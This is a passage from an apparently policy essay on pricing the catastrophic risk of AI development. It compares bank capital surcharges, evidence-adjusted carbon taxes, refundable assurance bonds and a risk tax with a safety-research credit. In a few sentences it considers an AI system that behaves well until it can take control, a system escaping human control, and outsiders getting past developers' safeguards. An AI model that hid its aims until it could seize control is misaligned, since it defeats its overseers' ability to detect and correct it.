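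The scores depend on features such as size, complexity and connections with other financial firms. The 2.18 figure comes from the returns of the 50 largest banks in each quarter from 1987 to 2014, which show how much rarer large losses are than small ones. By this formula, adding about 1.5 percentage points of capital halves a bank's chance of failure, so a bank whose failure would do five times as much damage as the reference bank's needs about 3.5 extra points. Officials don't have to know the reference bank's chance of failure or the damage in dollars, because both cancel out.

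The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in estimating damage. If one official thinks a bank is ten times as damaging as the reference bank and another thinks it is 100 times as damaging, they would set surcharges of 5% and 10%. The same disagreement would change a Pigouvian levy tenfold. Bank regulators can set surcharges this way because they can estimate how holding more capital affects a bank's chance of failure.

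The surcharge still depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. Under the international scoring method, JPMorgan Chase's surcharge would be between 9.6% and 12.4% if officials compared the bank with one that had $50 billion in assets, but only 2.5% to 3.2% if they compared it, as the Fed did, with a hypothetical bank just on the threshold of being dangerous. The Fed also had little data on losses large enough to ruin a giant bank, and government rescues had prevented some of the most informative losses.

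Officials and researchers are still revising the numbers behind the surcharge. Jiron, Passmore and Werman, in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, keep the framework but re-estimate the chance of failure and the damage, and choose the reference bank differently. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would adjust banks' scores for economic growth and average some measures over the year, so that banks gain less by shrinking briefly in December. EconoTimes, in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), reports that the Fed expects to finish the revision soon. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks now face higher surcharges under US rules than under the international method, and that the gap is the largest on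 record.

Officials might be able to rank AI developers too, since experts can agree about relative danger while disagreeing about the total. In the earlier illustrative example of a careful and a reckless developer, experts would only need to agree that the reckless one's runs are three times as dangerous. A score could include what a developer's models can do, how many important systems the models can access, and whether the public can download the models.

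But officials could not rank AI developers as they rank giant banks, by the damage their failure would do. Human extinction is the same loss whoever causes it, so officials would have to compare each developer's probability of causing it, which they cannot observe. AI also has no precaution whose effect has been measured as capital's has. For misuse, tests might provide a rough substitute. If outsiders got past the reference developer's safeguards in 10% of attempts, a developer whose models could do five times as much damage might have to keep that rate to 2%. Nobody has a comparable test for a system that escapes human control.

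Developers could also all be equally dangerous. If each of the reference developer's runs did $400 billion of harm, the others would only have to avoid doing more harm than that per run. A ranking could divide a charge fairly among developers, but officials would need another rule, such as a target, to set its size.

### Let the evidence move the rate

The economist Ross McKitrick proposed a carbon tax that rises and falls with the measured temperature of the atmosphere. People who expect rapid warming and people who expect almost none can both support it, because each group expects the measurements to prove it right. A company planning a power station would have to forecast the temperature to forecast its tax bill, so it would want accurate forecasts. People would still have to agree on how many dollars to charge per degree.

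*(Private)-Retroactive Carbon Pricing [(P)ReCaP]* (Bengio, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) also proposes correcting the charge on past emissions as evidence of the harm comes in. About half of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air in 30 years, but companies and governments typically plan only two to five years ahead. A company could therefore pay an insurer now to cover later corrections. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company pays a charge of $50 a tonne now and the insurer expects corrections to add $20. The insurer would ask for a little over $20, so the company would face the expected cost of the corrections when deciding how much to emit. Insurers would also compete to build better climate models.

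Officials could adjust an AI levy in response to accidents, near-misses or test results. Suppose officials in the illustrative example first treat the three estimates as equally likely, which gives a levy of $135 billion and stops every run. They also agree that the models already in use have a 60% chance of causing a serious near-miss each year if the highest estimate is right, 5% if the middle one is and 1% if the lowest is. After one quiet year, the levy falls to $70 billion. After four quiet years, it is about $7.5 billion, and developers carry out 25 runs. A near-miss in the first year would instead raise the levy to $364 billion.

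A rule like this can gradually settle a disagreement about probability, but only among people who agree on what the evidence would mean. Someone who thinks a dangerous system would behave well until it could take control expects years without incidents whichever estimate is right, so four such years give that person no reason to cut the levy.

The forecasting surveys suggest that this problem is serious. Even the best questions in the adversarial collaboration would have closed little of the gap between the two sides. Accidents may be even less informative. Most experts and most superforecasters on the 2026 panel expect a serious one by 2050, so its occurrence is unlikely to change many minds.

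A rate that starts low and rises with harm also fails if catastrophe comes without warning. If the highest illustrative estimate is right and the levy starts at zero, developers carry out 100 runs with a total risk of about 1%, perhaps without an accident that would raise the rate. Retroactive charges would come too late. Test results are a better signal than accidents because testers may find a dangerous ability before it hurts anyone, but developers would have a reason to hide what their models can do. It would be safer to start with a high charge and reduce it as good evidence arrived.

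### Take a deposit and give it back

Charles Perrings proposed a charge of this kind, the *assurance bond*, in 1989, and developed it with Robert Costanza the following year. A firm whose activity might harm the environment in unknown ways deposits a sum equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it could do. The firm gets the money back, with interest, as it shows that the damage has not happened or will be smaller than people feared. If the damage does happen, the government spends the deposit on repairs.

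To set a bond, officials have to estimate the worst case but not its probability. The firm has to provide evidence that its activity is safe, whereas under an ordinary levy officials have to justify their estimate of the danger. American coal companies already post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Those bonds are fairly simple to run because an inspector can estimate the cost of restoring a hillside and later check that it has been restored.

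The worst damage in the illustrative example is $4 quadrillion, which no company could deposit, so the government would have to choose a smaller sum more or less arbitrarily. Suppose it asks for $10 billion per run, and tying up that money costs the developer 5% a year more than the interest it earns. The effect then depends on when the government returns the deposit:

| When the developer gets its money back | Cost to the developer | Runs carried out |
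|---|---|---|
| After one year | $0.5 billion | 95 |
| After five years | $2.5 billion | 75 |
| Never | At least $10 billion | None |

With a deposit, the disagreement about probability becomes one about how much evidence of safety is enough to return the money. An official who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely might return it after one year without an incident, while a worried official could always ask for another test, because no developer can prove that its system will never cause a catastrophe.

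The government could reduce the problem by fixing the refund conditions before training starts. It might return half the deposit if outside testers find no dangerous abilities, and the rest after two years of restricted use. Experts would probably agree more easily on these conditions than on a probability, though the more worried ones would want more conditions.

Deposits reward developers for producing evidence much more directly than a flat levy does. In the illustrative case, a developer that satisfies the officials a year sooner saves $500 million per run. But a developer that is sure its model is safe expects to get the deposit back, so it counts little more than the cost of waiting for the refund. Optimism therefore weakens the deterrent, much as it weakens liability. Start-ups would also find it harder than the largest companies to raise the money.

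### Tax development and credit safety research

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed a simpler rule in a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. According to *The AI Trilemma*, the Council's interview about the essay, Mallaby thinks American policymakers have to encourage innovation, prevent a national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public, and that the measures now on offer are too piecemeal. His "risk tax" would charge a developer 5% of the cost of developing a model, minus a credit of 25% of its spending on safety research. A developer would owe $50 million on a $1 billion model before the credit, and spending $200 million on safety research would cancel the tax.

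Regulators can calculate 5% of a budget without a probability, but the rate still implies one. With the illustrative loss of $4 quadrillion, $50 million is the right levy for a run that adds a 1 in 80 million chance of catastrophe, which is close to the lowest of the three estimates. If the middle estimate is right, the levy is 80 times too low. The levy would also stop at most one of the 100 runs in the illustrative example, so the policy would have to reduce risk almost entirely through the credit.

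The credit lowers the developer's cost for a dollar of safety research to 75 cents. Spending $200 million on research saves the developer $50 million in tax, so a developer that cares only about profit will do the research if it expects at least $150 million of other benefits for itself, such as a more reliable product. The credit therefore encourages research that developers already nearly wanted to do more than research whose benefits go mainly to the public.

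Relabelling existing work as safety research would be much cheaper for a developer than doing more of it. A developer that already spends $200 million on making its model follow instructions could call all of that work safety research and pay no tax. An inspector would find the claim hard to reject, as with a credit for safety compute. Auditors could check that the developer had spent the money, but not how much it would have spent without the credit. The government could limit the credit to work with less commercial value, such as tests by outsiders, but this would exclude some useful research.

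Even genuine safety research may not reduce the risk by much, and the reduction needed to justify its cost depends on the disputed probability. If a run in the illustrative example does $4 billion of expected harm, $200 million of research on that run must remove at least 5% of the risk to be worthwhile. With the highest estimate, it has to remove only 0.05%. With the lowest, the expected harm is only $40 million, so the research is not worth $200 million even if it removes all the risk.

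Research that other developers can use passes the test more easily because it can reduce the risk from many runs. If the middle estimate is right, a published method that removed 1% of the risk from each of 60 runs would prevent $2.4 billion of expected harm. This is a good reason to offer a larger credit for published research than for work a developer keeps to itself, unless publishing it would also help people build more dangerous systems.
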